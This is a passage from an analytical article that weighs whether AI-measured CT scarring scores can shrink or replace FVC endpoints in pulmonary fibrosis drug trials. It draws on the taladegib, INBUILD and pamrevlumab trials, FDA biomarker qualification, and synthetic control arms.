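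√[ (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂)) ]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients in the two arms. For FVC, with 16 and 18 patients and an effect size of 0.78, this comes to √(0.118 + 0.009), or about 0.36. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives an interval from 0.08 to 1.48. At the top of that range, 8 patients per arm would be enough. At the bottom, the trial would need about 2,400, more than five times as many per arm as ALOFT-IPF.

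FVC and lung volume were measured in the same patients, so their results share some chance variation, and the difference between the two effects can be estimated somewhat more precisely than either effect alone. But even if changes in the two had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between their effect sizes would be about 0.17. The observed difference was 0.09, so the trial doesn't show that measuring lung volume instead would require fewer patients.

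Fibrosis extent did worse than FVC. Its difference between the arms was not statistically significant, and its effect size implies that a trial would need 39 patients per arm, 50% more than with FVC. This is awkward for Qureight. Pinching reported in November 2026 that the company had argued in a peer-reviewed viewpoint that fibrosis extent should be the principal structural imaging biomarker in antifibrotic trials. This trial provides no evidence that measuring scar directly makes trials smaller, though there may be other good reasons to do it.

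The largest effect was on vessel volume, but it may partly reflect the change in lung volume. The changes are in percentage points, which suggests that Qureight divided vessel volume by lung volume. If a 4-litre lung contains 0.25 litres of vessels and expands by 142 millilitres, the vessels' share falls by 0.21 points even if their volume stays the same, which is most of the 0.25-point fall in the taladegib group. Lung expansion would also reduce the share taken up by scar. For a patient with 15% fibrosis, the same expansion would lower that share by about half a point, compared with the reported fall of 1.32 points.

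Another problem is that more scans were missing from the taladegib group. Qureight's analysis covered 16 of the 21 patients assigned to the drug and 18 of the 20 assigned to placebo. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but the patients who remain may not be comparable. If the five missing taladegib patients had done badly, the drug would appear more effective than it was.

Patients could also often have guessed what they were taking. According to HCPLive, more than half of those on taladegib had a changed sense of taste, muscle spasms or hair loss, and none of the placebo patients reported these effects. Patients who believe they are on the drug may try harder in a breathing test. This is a reason to measure scar, which doesn't depend on effort in the same way. It is a weaker reason to measure lung volume, because a hopeful patient may also take a deeper breath in the scanner.

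Toby Maher, first author of the trial's main paper, told ConsultantLive, "We never want to get too excited about small trials," but he thought an improvement within three months suggested that the drug worked better than earlier ones.

### Brainomix's analysis of the same trial

In September 2026 Brainomix presented its own post hoc analysis of 34 patients from ENV-IPF-101, using its e-Lung software. The trial's main paper had already reported another set of scan measurements, so there are three sets to compare. The P values for Brainomix's analysis come from *Four Major Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Advances From 2026* (McCrear, 2026).

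| Analysis | Lung volume, taladegib and placebo | P value | Measure of disease | Change, taladegib and placebo | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main paper | +207 mL, −56 mL | 0.004 | Interstitial lung disease | −9.4%, +1.1% | 0.047 |
| Qureight | +142 mL, −113 mL | 0.014 | Fibrosis only | −1.32 points, +1.32 points | 0.063 |
| Brainomix | +204 mL, −60 mL | 0.003 | Total disease extent | −2.9%, +1.0% | 0.012 |

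The three analyses give similar estimates of how much the drug improved lung volume relative to placebo. Subtracting the placebo change from the taladegib change gives 262 millilitres for the main paper, 255 for Qureight and 264 for Brainomix. But within each group, Qureight's figures are 50 to 65 millilitres lower than the others. The cause is unclear, but the gap had almost no effect on the comparison because the same software measured both groups. Without a placebo group, Qureight's analysis would have suggested a noticeably smaller benefit.

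The disease measurements agree less well, partly because Fibr8 measures scarring, while the other two totals cover interstitial lung disease more broadly. Even those two differ, with a fall of 9.4% in the main paper and 2.9% in Brainomix's analysis. One may be a relative change and the other a change in percentage points.

Brainomix also reported a significant difference in the total extent of fibrosis, according to Imaging Technology News' *Brainomix, Endeavor BioMedicines Present Positive AI Imaging Results in IPF Clinical Trial* (2026), while Qureight's difference in fibrosis fell just short of significance. A small change in a few patients' results could move either P value across 0.05, so this doesn't show that e-Lung is more sensitive. If Brainomix used a simple test on the same 16 and 18 patients, its P value for total disease extent would correspond to an effect size of about 0.9,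 and a trial would need 19 patients per arm. That is half as many as for Fibr8, but the plausible ranges overlap almost completely.

Agreement between the analyses makes it less likely that a software error created the improvement in lung volume. But all three used the same patients, so if chance had put more of the stable ones in the taladegib group, all three would have overestimated the drug's effect. A further trial is a better test. In October 2026, Waldron reported in *Endeavor’s threat to IPF incumbents increases after phase 2 win* a Phase 2b result suggesting that taladegib could reverse the disease. This makes it less likely that the earlier improvement was due to chance, but it doesn't show whether scans could have detected it with fewer patients than FVC.

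### A larger test in INBUILD

Better evidence on sample size comes from INBUILD, a trial of nintedanib in 663 people whose lungs were becoming more scarred from diseases other than IPF. Of these, 474 joined an optional scan study, with scans planned at the start, 24 weeks and 52 weeks. *Quantitative CT Predicts Progression, Nintedanib Effect in PPF* (McCrear, 2026) describes how researchers, including George, measured these scans with two algorithms.

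One, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), combines the quantitative lung fibrosis score with scores for honeycombing and ground-glass opacity to give the total extent of interstitial lung disease. The other, Brainomix's e-Lung, also reports a total. The researchers had usable baseline results from the UCLA algorithm for 403 patients (197 on nintedanib and 206 on placebo) and from e-Lung for 371 (179 and 192).

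Both algorithms detected an effect of nintedanib. At 24 weeks, the relative difference in total disease extent favoured the drug by 7% on the UCLA score (interval 2% to 11%) and 8% on e-Lung (interval 4% to 12%). At 52 weeks, it was 7% on both (interval 2% to 12%). The effect was about as large at six months as at a year, which supports the idea that scans could shorten a trial. To show that scans work better than FVC, researchers would also need to compare the effect sizes of both measures at 24 weeks in the same patients.

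The P value for the UCLA score at 24 weeks was 0.005. With about 200 patients in each group, that corresponds to an effect size of roughly 0.28, so a new trial would need about 200 patients per arm. For e-Lung the P value was below 0.001, which corresponds to an effect size of at least 0.34, so a trial would need at most about 135 patients per arm. These estimates are rough because some patients probably lacked a usable second scan, which would make the true effect sizes somewhat larger. E-Lung's advantage was no longer apparent at 52 weeks.

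Even so, these estimates are far from the 10 to 39 patients per arm implied by Qureight's scan results for taladegib. Taladegib may be a stronger drug, and the INBUILD patients had different diseases. But small trials often exaggerate effects, particularly the successful ones that companies publicise. A company planning a trial of a drug similar to nintedanib would be wise to start from the INBUILD estimates.

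Changes on the scans correlated only moderately with changes in FVC. For the UCLA score, the correlations were −0.35 in both groups at 24 weeks, and −0.37 on nintedanib and −0.46 on placebo at 52 weeks. For e-Lung, they ranged from −0.29 to −0.38. The correlations are negative because FVC tends to fall as disease spreads. Squaring them shows that changes on the scans accounted for only 8% to 21% of the variation in FVC changes.

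The researchers concluded that scans provide information that FVC doesn't, including structural changes. That is plausible, but measurement error would also weaken the correlation. If real differences between patients made up 60% of the variation in each measurement and error made up the rest, even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only 0.6.

### Choosing patients who are likely to get worse

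Scans could also make a trial smaller by helping to choose patients. In INBUILD's placebo group, people with more disease on their first scan lost FVC faster over the next year. For several scan scores, patients above the median also had an average of 40 to 65 fewer days that year than those below it before they died or their FVC fell by at least 10 percentage points of the predicted value.

A drug that slows decline can prevent more loss in people who decline quickly. Suppose it halves the loss of FVC and the standard deviation is 250 millilitres. If patients on placebo lose 150 millilitres, the drug prevents 75 millilitres of that loss, and the trial needs 175 patients per arm. If the company selects patients who would lose 200 on placebo, the drug prevents 100 and the trial needs only 98 per arm. But if half of candidates qualify, the company has to scan 196 people for each arm. It saves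 on treatment and follow-up, though recruitment may take longer.

Companies can also use scans to balance the groups in a trial. AstraZeneca used e-Lung to sort patients by their risk of decline in a mid-stage trial of tralokinumab, according to pharmaphorum, but later abandoned the drug because of its weak clinical results. Better measurement can help a company stop an ineffective drug sooner, which saves money.

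### Why the choice of software matters

The two INBUILD algorithms agreed closely on lung volume, and their measurements of disease correlated strongly. They differed more on how much of the lung was diseased in total, mainly because they measured ground-glass opacity differently. Strongly correlated results can still differ in this way, because the correlation would be perfect even if one algorithm always gave a figure a third higher than the other.

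This can change the apparent size of a drug's effect. Suppose both algorithms classify 12% of a patient's lung as scar, but one classifies another 10% as ground-glass opacity and the other only 4%, for totals of 22% and 16%. If the scar then grows by two percentage points, the first total rises by 9% in relative terms and the second by 12.5%. A drug that prevented this growth would appear more effective with the second algorithm, while one that cleared ground-glass opacity without affecting scar would appear more effective with the first.

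A company therefore needs to choose its software before the trial starts, based on what the drug is supposed to do. The choice also affects who can join. INBUILD accepted only patients with fibrosis covering more than 10% of the lung, and someone close to such a limit could qualify with one algorithm but not another. An expected effect size from one algorithm also may not hold for another, so it would be better to run the chosen software on scans from an earlier trial and calculate the effect size and spread from those. Switching software mid-trial would require remeasuring every earlier scan.

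Software also differs in how many scans it can analyse. At the start of INBUILD, the UCLA algorithm gave usable results for 85% of the substudy's patients and e-Lung for 78%. Missing results can cancel out a gain in sensitivity. In the taladegib example, a trial would need 21 patients per arm if it measured lung volume and 26 if it measured FVC. But if only 78% of patients had usable scans, the company would have to enrol 27 per arm to measure lung volume. Some patients would miss breathing tests too, so the actual difference would depend on how often each measurement was missing.

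### PROPEL-IPF

Contineum Therapeutics, an American drug company, is using Fibr8 as a prespecified secondary endpoint in its PROPEL-IPF trial. Prespecified means the company commits to the measurement before seeing the results. A thorough plan also specifies the software version, the scan dates, the statistical test and how missing scans will be handled.

Without such a plan, analysts can try many measurements and report only those that showed a benefit. If a drug does nothing and they test four unrelated measurements, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 19%, and with ten measurements it is 40%. Lung measurements are related, so the true chance would be lower, but every extra algorithm, time point or way of expressing the result would still raise it. AJMC lists Air8 among the four tools used on the taladegib scans, but neither AJMC nor ConsultantLive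 reports an airway result. There may be an innocent reason, but a published plan would let outsiders see which results were missing.

Choosing the best measurement after seeing the results also leads to trials that are too small. The largest of several uncertain estimates is usually partly the result of luck, so the effect would probably be smaller in the next trial. Qureight's table suggests that a taladegib trial measuring vessel volume would need just 10 patients per arm, but a trial that small could miss a real benefit.

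Fibr8 is a secondary endpoint in PROPEL-IPF, so it will not decide whether the trial succeeds. In many trials, secondary endpoints count as formal evidence only if the drug first succeeds on the primary endpoint. Boehringer Ingelheim has given scans a more important role in DROP-FPF, a Phase 3 trial of nerandomilast in people with a family history of pulmonary fibrosis and early signs of the disease. Brainomix (2026) describes DROP-FPF as the first Phase 3 trial in interstitial lung disease to use an automated scan measurement as a co-primary endpoint.

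Even using a scan measurement as a co-primary endpoint may not make a trial smaller, because the drug usually has to succeed on both endpoints. If a trial had an 80% chance of success on each, and the two were independent, its chance of succeeding on both would be 64%. The company would have to enrol more patients to get back to 80%.

If Contineum reports effect sizes for both Fibr8 and FVC, PROPEL-IPF could provide a fairer comparison than the taladegib analysis, because the company chose Fibr8 in advance. A larger effect size for Fibr8 would support using it in smaller early trials. If FVC again had the larger effect size, as it did with taladegib, measuring scar might still help explain how a drug works, but it would not reduce the number of patients needed.

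## Whether less scarring on a scan means patients do better

PROPEL-IPF could show that Fibr8 can detect a drug's effect with fewer patients than FVC requires. It wouldn't show whether the effect matters to those patients. In Qureight's 2024 study, people with more scarring died sooner on average, but a drug that reduces scarring won't necessarily help them live longer or feel better.

A prognostic biomarker is a measurement that predicts how patients will fare. For it to serve as a surrogate endpoint, a treatment that changes the measurement must also change patients' outcomes, in the expected direction and by a predictable amount.

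### How a drug can improve the scan but not the patient

Suppose researchers scan 200 untreated patients twice, a year apart. Scar grows quickly in 100 and slowly in the other 100. Over the next three years, 40 patients in the fast group and 20 in the slow group die. Scar growth is therefore a good prognostic biomarker, because it separates patients with a 40% risk of death from those with a 20% risk.

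Another 200 similar patients take a drug that slows the scarring in half of those whose scar would have grown quickly. Their second scans show fast growth in 50 patients and slow growth in 150. If the growing scar itself kills people, the 50 patients whose scarring the drug slowed have a 20% risk of death instead of 40%. Deaths fall from 60 to 50.

Scarring may instead be a by-product of repeated injury to the air sacs, which could also cause the sudden attacks that kill patients. A drug might then block the scarring without reducing the injury. The scans would look just as good, but the 50 patients whose scarring slowed would keep their 40% risk, and 60 people would still die. Scar growth would still predict death among the treated patients, since 40% of the fast group would die (20 of 50) and 27% of the slow group (40 of 150). Researchers who followed only treated patients could mistake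 this pattern for evidence that slowing the scarring had helped.

A drug can also cause harm unrelated to scarring. If it prevents 10 deaths by slowing the scarring but causes 15 by damaging the liver, 65 people die instead of 60, and the scans don't show the liver damage.

### The case for measuring scar

Qureight's chief scientist, Simon Walsh, argued for measuring the extent of fibrosis in a November 2026 Viewpoint in the *European Respiratory Journal*. FVC measures an effect of fibrosis, and other things affect it too. If a drug is meant to slow the build-up of scar, Walsh wrote, "trials should measure that scar tissue directly." According to Pinching, the paper proposes the scan measurement as a complement to FVC and as the leading candidate for FDA qualification, the agency's formal process for accepting biomarkers.

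Walsh makes a good argument for using scans to find out whether a drug does what its designers intended. A drug that slows scarring should leave the lungs less stiff, which should preserve FVC and keep the patient less breathless and alive for longer. Scarring comes before FVC in that chain, so fewer other things can affect it, and this makes it a better test of the drug's mechanism. But it is also further removed from the patient's symptoms and survival, so it may be a worse test than FVC of whether the drug helps the patient.

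The case for judging a treatment by scans is stronger in patients whose FVC has not yet begun to fall. The DROP-FPF trial will use automated scan measurements to test whether early treatment with nerandomilast slows the disease before lung function declines, HCPLive reports. Many people at that stage may feel well, so the trial can't easily show that treatment makes them feel better, and it depends more than most trials on the assumption that less scarring now means less illness later.

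Qureight accepts that the evidence for a surrogate endpoint is incomplete. It told Pinching that this would require trial-level data on treatment-driven changes in fibrosis, and proof that slowing fibrosis predicts how patients feel, function or survive. Trial-level evidence comes from comparing whole trials with one another instead of individual patients. For each trial j, researchers take the drug's effect on scar, aⱼ, and its effect on an outcome such as death, bⱼ, and fit a line:

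bⱼ = α + βaⱼ + eⱼ

Here β is how much the outcome improves for each unit of scar prevented, and eⱼ is trial j's distance from the line. For a good surrogate, these distances are small. The constant α should also be close to zero, because otherwise a drug with no effect on scar would still appear to change survival.

A trial with hundreds of patients provides only one point on the graph, and often an imprecise one. *Pamrevlumab for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Raghu, Richeldi and colleagues, 2024) describes ZEPHYRUS-1, a Phase 3 trial of the IPF drug pamrevlumab in 356 patients. Twenty-three patients died in each group. The hazard ratio was 1.00, but its confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 1.79, so the drug might have cut the death rate by almost half or raised it by more than three-quarters. Researchers would need many such trials, including some of drugs that clearly work, to draw a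 reliable line through the points.

FVC would give more precise points than deaths, but it is itself an imperfect surrogate. Raghu and colleagues note that pirfenidone and nintedanib slowed FVC decline in Phase 3 trials without improving patients' symptoms or quality of life. A measurement that only predicted FVC would have the same weakness.

### Pamrevlumab

Pamrevlumab is an antibody that blocks connective tissue growth factor, a protein involved in scarring. Its developer, FibroGen, tested it in a Phase 2 trial called PRAISE, in which 50 patients received the drug and 53 received placebo for 48 weeks. Nobody in the trial could take another antifibrotic, according to *The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*.

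The results looked promising. The review *Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* reports that FVC fell by 2.9 percentage points of the predicted value on pamrevlumab and 7.2 on placebo. Of the treated patients, 10% got markedly worse or died, compared with 31% on placebo. Scarring, measured on scans with the quantitative lung fibrosis (QLF) score, grew by 24.5 millilitres on the drug and 86.7 on placebo, according to *Improved quality of life, reduced quantitative lung fibrosis*. Quality of life also favoured pamrevlumab, but *Pulmonary Fibrosis and Diabetes Mellitus* notes that this difference was not statistically significant.

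FibroGen then ran two Phase 3 trials, each more than three times as large. The figures for ZEPHYRUS-2 come from the EU Clinical Trials Register's *Zephyrus II* (2024). In each cell, the pamrevlumab figure comes before the placebo figure.

| Trial | Patients | Change in FVC | Change in scar (QLF) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAISE | 103 | −2.9 and −7.2 points | +24.5 and +86.7 mL | – |
| ZEPHYRUS-1 | 356 | −260 and −330 mL | +251 and +268 mL | 23 and 23 |
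| ZEPHYRUS-2 | 372 | −300 and −330 mL | +255 and +269 mL | 16 and 15 |

In ZEPHYRUS-1, the difference in FVC was 70 millilitres in the drug's favour (confidence interval −60 to 190, P = 0.29). The difference in scar was 17 millilitres, also in the drug's favour (confidence interval from 103 millilitres less scar to 70 more, P = 0.71). Patients' reports of their symptoms didn't differ significantly either. FibroGen stopped ZEPHYRUS-2 because of these results, when only 103 patients had completed the 48 weeks, so that trial's figures for FVC and scar come from about 150 people.

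FibroGen's early FVC results were misleading in much the same way as its scan results. In PRAISE, pamrevlumab appeared to reduce FVC loss by 60% and scar growth by 72%. In ZEPHYRUS-1, the reductions were 21% and 6%. The scan result shrank more, but the comparison is rough. PRAISE's scar figures probably cover 24 weeks rather than 48, and the ZEPHYRUS-1 analysts assigned patients who died the worst value observed after the start of the trial. Both differences would tend to make scar growth look larger in ZEPHYRUS-1.

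Raghu and colleagues do not know why the drug failed, but they suggest several reasons. The Phase 2 trials were small. Patients in ZEPHYRUS-1 had worse lung function, more severe symptoms and a longer time since diagnosis, so the drug may have come too late for some of them. Doctors could also add pirfenidone or nintedanib if a patient's breathing got worse, and did so for 19% of patients on pamrevlumab and 15% on placebo. These added drugs could have made the two groups harder to compare, but they are unlikely to have hidden a large benefit, because slightly more patients in the pamrevlumab group received them.

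Chance probably explains much of this. As with taladegib, agreement between measurements in the same small group of patients is little reassurance, because all of them would look better if more of the stable patients happened to be in the treated group.

The later trials, however, are still consistent with a link between less scarring and patient benefit. Pamrevlumab had little or no effect on scarring in Phase 3, and patients did no better, as we would expect if scarring were a good surrogate. The evidence against it would be a drug that convincingly reduced scarring in a large trial and still failed to help patients. The ZEPHYRUS trials therefore give equally good reason to distrust favourable scans and favourable FVC results from small Phase 2 trials.

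Scans can also fail to show that a useful drug works. In *Effects of Nintedanib on Quantitative Lung Fibrosis Score in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, scar grew by 21.7 millilitres over six months in the 56 patients on nintedanib and by 37.3 in the 57 on placebo. The paper describes the growth on nintedanib only as "numerically smaller", although the drug slows the loss of FVC and regulators had approved it. A company relying on this scan result alone might have dropped the drug. The larger INBUILD substudy that McCrear describes did find that nintedanib had an effect on scans, though in other fibrotic diseases.

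### Bexotegrast and a related antibody

Bexotegrast is a pill that blocks two integrins, proteins that switch on TGF-β, a signal for scarring. Pliant Therapeutics tested it in INTEGRIS-IPF, a Phase 2a trial in which 89 patients took one of four doses and 31 took placebo, for at least 12 weeks. Patients could stay on pirfenidone or nintedanib. *Disease Mechanisms and Therapeutic Advances in Idiopathic and Progressive Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the trial mainly tested safety, and that side effects and other medical problems were about as common with bexotegrast (70%) as with placebo (68%).

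Its exploratory measurements of benefit were encouraging. Average FVC fell by 15.1 millilitres on bexotegrast and 74.1 on placebo, according to *Advances in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis diagnosis and treatment*. *Targeting Fibrosis* also describes antifibrotic effects on QLF and blood markers. However, each of the four dose groups had only about 22 patients.

The next trial, BEACON-IPF, was to measure the change in FVC over 52 weeks. Pliant stopped it in early 2025 on the recommendation of its independent safety board, after patients on bexotegrast had more IPF-related adverse events than those on placebo. Neither the scans nor the breathing tests in INTEGRIS-IPF had shown any sign of this.

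INTEGRIS-IPF was too small to reliably detect a rise in serious attacks. If 2% of placebo patients and 4% of treated patients had one within 12 weeks, there would be about one case on placebo and three or four on the drug in a trial of that size, which could easily be due to chance. Even so, bexotegrast is more troubling for scans than pamrevlumab, because it may have slowed scarring while harming patients in some other way. Scans from BEACON-IPF could help settle whether it did. If they showed clearly less scarring in the group that did worse, fibrosis extent would have failed as a surrogate for patient outcomes with this drug, and so would FVC if it was also better in that group.

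An earlier trial of a drug with a similar target is more hopeful, because its CT scans matched what was happening to patients. The drug, BG00011, is an antibody against one of the two integrins that bexotegrast blocks, and its developer ended the Phase 2 trial in 2019. After 26 weeks, FVC tended to worsen in patients on the antibody, fibrosis was increasing on their scans, and more of them were having acute attacks. The measurement closest to the drug's target, a blood or tissue test of TGF-β signalling, showed that the drug was reducing this signalling as intended, even though patients were doing worse.

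### How much change matters

Even if scar turns out to be a good surrogate, companies need to know how large a reduction is meaningful. BioCentury's *A new view of lung fibrosis in IPF* (2024) called working this out the next step for drug developers, after the first trial data showing a reduction in scar in IPF. Dixon and colleagues also wanted researchers to define the smallest meaningful changes using outcomes that matter to patients.

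*Minimum clinically important difference in Quantitative Lung Fibrosis score* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, *BMJ Open*, 2025) estimated the smallest change in QLF score that matters clinically. It pooled PRAISE with an earlier trial in which every patient received pamrevlumab, and analysed 152 people who had follow-up after week 24. At least two of the five authors worked for FibroGen.

Their first method starts from changes that doctors already consider meaningful, such as 5 points on a questionnaire about symptoms and daily life, scored from 0 to 100. Among patients who had worsened by about this much at 24 weeks, the average increase in scar on their scans was 4.4 percentage points. For a meaningful fall in FVC (3.4 percentage points of the predicted value), the average increase was 3.6 percentage points.

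Kim and colleagues also found that patients whose scar had grown by at least 2 percentage points at week 24 had about four times the hazard of death of the others (hazard ratio 4.04, P = 0.041). The ratio was 4.98 (P = 0.05) for a cut-off of 1 point and 6.37 (P = 0.024) for a cut-off of 20 millilitres. They recommend 2 points as a conservative threshold. The 3-point change in the patient whose scar grows from 15% to 18% of his lungs would be large enough to be associated with a higher risk of death, but smaller than the average change in patients who felt noticeably worse.

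These hazard ratios are very uncertain. A ratio of 4.04 with a P value of 0.041 implies a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 15. The researchers tried several cut-offs on the same patients. They also had to exclude 13 people who died before week 24, so the results leave out some of the patients who declined fastest.

A larger study from November 2026, *Deep learning–based quantification of CT changes after 1 year of pirfenidone treatment*, suggests a much weaker association. It followed 436 patients at two South Korean hospitals for a median of 45 months, during which 175 died and 19 had a lung transplant. Each increase of 5 percentage points in fibrosis over the first year was associated with a 16% higher hazard of death or transplant (hazard ratio 1.16, interval 1.06 to 1.27), after adjustment for other risk factors. Each 5-point increase in normal lung was associated with a 10% lower hazard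 (0.90, interval 0.85 to 0.96).

At that rate, 2 points of extra scar would raise the hazard by about 6%. Scar would have to spread across another 47% of the lung to quadruple it. The studies used different software, and a cut-off compares two groups whose average scar growth may differ by much more than 2 points, so the results don't have to match. But they differ so much that a fourfold risk is probably an overestimate, and the lower end of Kim and colleagues' interval is more plausible.

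The South Korean study shows, in a fairly large group, that a second scan helps to predict the outlook of people already on treatment. A doctor could use that, and so could a company choosing patients for a trial. But the study can't show that slowing scarring helps patients. Everyone in it took pirfenidone for at least a year, so there was no untreated group in which to compare scar growth and survival, as in the invented example where researchers follow only treated patients. The study also excluded anyone who died or stopped the drug in the first year.

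How patients feel is only loosely related to their scans. In the two pamrevlumab trials, changes in QLF correlated with changes in the questionnaire score at 0.27 to 0.30, so scar growth accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how patients' symptoms changed. The correlations for FVC were stronger, from −0.51 to −0.64. Questionnaires are noisy, which weakens any correlation, but a company will still need patients' own reports of their symptoms to claim that its drug makes them feel better.

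A threshold for one patient is also the wrong standard for the average difference between two groups. Nintedanib's average advantage over placebo was 15.6 millilitres of scar, below the 20-millilitre cut-off, but that average could combine large benefits for some patients with none for others. Trials could report how many patients in each group crossed the threshold, as well as the averages.

### What the FDA would need

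A company can agree with the FDA to use a biomarker in trials of one drug. If the FDA qualifies the biomarker for a stated purpose, any company can rely on it for that purpose without repeating the whole justification. Applicants for qualification submit a letter of intent, then a plan for the supporting studies, and finally the full evidence.

The stated purpose is called the context of use, and it largely determines how much evidence the FDA needs. One context might be measuring fibrosis extent on a first scan to pick adults with IPF who are likely to get worse within a year. Studies of prognosis, such as Qureight's 2024 paper, could support that. The FDA has already qualified a similar measurement, total kidney volume, for selecting patients in trials of polycystic kidney disease. A more ambitious context would be using the change in fibrosis extent over 52 weeks in place of survival,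 which would need the trial-level evidence that Qureight says is missing.

Accelerated approval is an intermediate option. It lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, and the agency usually requires a further trial to confirm that benefit. A drug that clearly reduced scarring might qualify sooner this way, but companies developing IPF drugs can already win ordinary approval with FVC, so many would have little reason to take the risk.

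Whatever the context, applicants have to show that the measurement is accurate and repeatable, which is called analytical validation. For QLF, Kim and colleagues cite a reproducibility coefficient of about 0.4 percentage points. This is the typical error of one measurement, 0.14 points, multiplied by 2.77 (1.96 × √2, because a change involves errors in two scans). If a patient's lungs have not changed, two measurements should differ by less than 0.4 points 95% of the time, so a 2-point change is well beyond measurement error. Qureight would need a similar figure for Fibr8, and the Dice scores in its 2024 paper don't provide one.

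Clinical validation then has to show that the measurement reflects what the applicant claims it does, in the patients and for the purpose named in the context of use. The choice of software matters again here, because a 2-point threshold on QLF may correspond to a different figure on Fibr8. Companies might make faster progress by pooling trial scans and running every algorithm on them, though competitors have obvious reasons not to.

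Walsh's Viewpoint describes fibrosis burden as a candidate for FDA qualification, so the agency had not qualified it as of November 2026. Companies can still use scan measurements as endpoints, as Contineum is doing with Fibr8.

### Rules for measurements made by AI

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI used to support decisions about drugs. The agency asks companies to define the question the model will help answer and the model's context of use, assess the risk, then plan, carry out and document tests in proportion to that risk. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. Using Fibr8 as a secondary endpoint alongside FVC carries a fairly low risk. If Fibr8 were the only evidence that a drug worked, an error could put an ineffective drug on the market, and the FDA would expect much stronger evidence that the model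 was reliable.

The closest precedent is AIM-NASH, software from the American company PathAI that analyses images of liver biopsies in trials for a fatty liver disease now called MASH. It scores fat, inflammation, damaged cells and scarring, and a pathologist checks the result and can reject it. Pathologists often disagree about these scores, so more consistent scoring should reduce random variation in trial results. The European Medicines Agency accepted AIM-NASH for use in trials in March 2025. The FDA qualified it that December, making it the first AI tool to go through the agency's qualification programme for drug development.

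The precedent covers only part of what Qureight would have to show. Regulators had accepted biopsy scores as endpoints in MASH trials before AIM-NASH existed, so PathAI had to show only that its software could help produce those scores reliably. Qureight would have to show that Fibr8 can help measure scarring reliably and also that the amount of scar on a CT scan is worth measuring as an endpoint, which the software's accuracy cannot establish.

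The European agency accepted a locked version of AIM-NASH. PathAI can make minor improvements, but a major change would need a new qualification. A trial needs a locked version too, because an update can show changes that never happened in the patients. Suppose scar grows from 15% to 18% of the lung on placebo and from 15% to 16.5% on a drug, and a new version of the software measures a tenth more scar than the old one. If the company measures the first scans with the old version and the last scans with the new one, the final results will be 19.8% on placebo and about 18.2% on the drug. Growth on the drug appears to more than double, from 1.5 points to 3.2. The difference between the groups changes much less, from 1.5 points to about 1.65, but only if the switch affects both groups equally. If the company measures some patients' final scans with the old version and others with the new one,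 the extra variation could hide the drug's effect.

The simplest solution is to keep using the old version until the trial ends. A company that wants the improvements can remeasure every scan with the new version, but it should decide to do so before anyone knows which patients took the drug, and it should report both sets of results. Remeasuring can't change who was admitted to the trial. Under INBUILD's rule of more than 10% fibrosis, a patient measured at 9.5% by the old version would have been turned away, even though the new version would have measured about 10.5%.

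## Using past patients as a comparison group

Qureight also uses its scan measurements to find past patients who resemble the people in a trial. It sells these comparison groups as synthetic control arms or synthetic study arms. The patients are real people, not AI inventions, and their scans and breathing tests are already on Qureight's platform.

Other terms add to the confusion. Qureight says it "digitally twins" trial patients with past ones, and Thillai spoke of a "virtual control group" in an interview with Foster for *When placebos aren't an option*. *AI Digital Twins and Synthetic Data* (Bertolini, 2025) defines a digital twin as a simulated model of one patient that predicts the course of the disease, and synthetic data as an artificial dataset with the statistical properties of a real one. Qureight's comparison patients fit neither definition because they are real people, whom the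 company matches to trial patients using scans that AI has measured.

### Building the group

Analysts start with past patients who would have qualified for the trial, applying the same limits on age, FVC and other treatments, and leave out anyone without the necessary follow-up tests. They also need a starting date for each person. For a trial patient this is usually the day of the first dose, but a past patient may have had a dozen hospital visits and will look healthier at the first than at the last. Requiring a breathing test a year later creates another bias, because it excludes patients who died in the meantime.

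The remaining patients may still have milder or more severe disease than those in the trial. A common remedy is the propensity score, the estimated chance that a person with certain characteristics is in the trial and not in the pool of past patients:

e(x) = P(in the trial | x)

Here x is a list of baseline measurements, such as age, FVC and fibrosis extent. Analysts can match each trial patient with a past patient who has nearly the same score. Or they can keep everyone and weight each past patient by e/(1 − e), so that those who most resemble the trial patients count for more.

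Suppose 100 people take a drug, 80 with moderate scarring and 20 with extensive scarring, and the pool contains 200 past patients of each kind. The score is 80/280 (about 0.29) for moderate scarring and 20/220 (about 0.09) for extensive scarring. The weights are therefore 0.4 and 0.1, so the weighted pool counts as 80 moderate and 20 extensive cases, the same mix as in the trial.

If past patients with moderate scarring lost 130 millilitres of FVC in a year and those with extensive scarring lost 230, their unweighted average loss is 180 and their weighted average is 150. If the treated patients also lost 150, the drug had no effect, but without the weights it would appear to have reduced the loss by 30 millilitres. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, since the 400 past patients provide about as much information as 294 equally weighted ones.

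Qureight has applied its method to AP01, an inhaled form of pirfenidone that Avalyn had tested without a placebo group. Qureight filtered past patients by the trial's entry criteria, then used scan measurements to narrow them to a closely matched pool. It drew more than 10,000 random control groups from this pool and kept the 1,000 that best matched the treated patients. Qureight's public descriptions of the method don't mention a propensity score.

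This is a reasonable way to choose groups if the analysts match them only on baseline data. But the same patients appear in many of the 1,000 groups, so the groups don't provide 1,000 times as much evidence as one would. The uncertainty depends on how many different patients are in the pool, and Qureight's announcement doesn't give that number.

### Differences that matching can't remove

Matching and weighting can only balance recorded characteristics. Suppose some patients lose 300 millilitres of FVC a year and others lose 100, and nothing in their baseline data distinguishes the two groups. The fast decliners may be less likely to join a trial because many soon become too ill to travel. If they make up a quarter of the treated patients and half of the matched past patients, the average losses are 150 and 200 millilitres. A useless drug would then appear to reduce the annual loss by 50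 millilitres, more than a third of treprostinil's advantage over placebo.

Adding more past patients makes a false result more likely. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 250 millilitres, a comparison of 100 treated and 100 past patients would show a significant benefit from this useless drug 29% of the time, instead of the usual 2.5%. With thousands of past patients, this rises to about half the time, because the comparison is more precise but still wrong by 50 millilitres. Random assignment avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how fast a patient is declining, so any imbalance between the groups is due to chance, which the significance test allows for.

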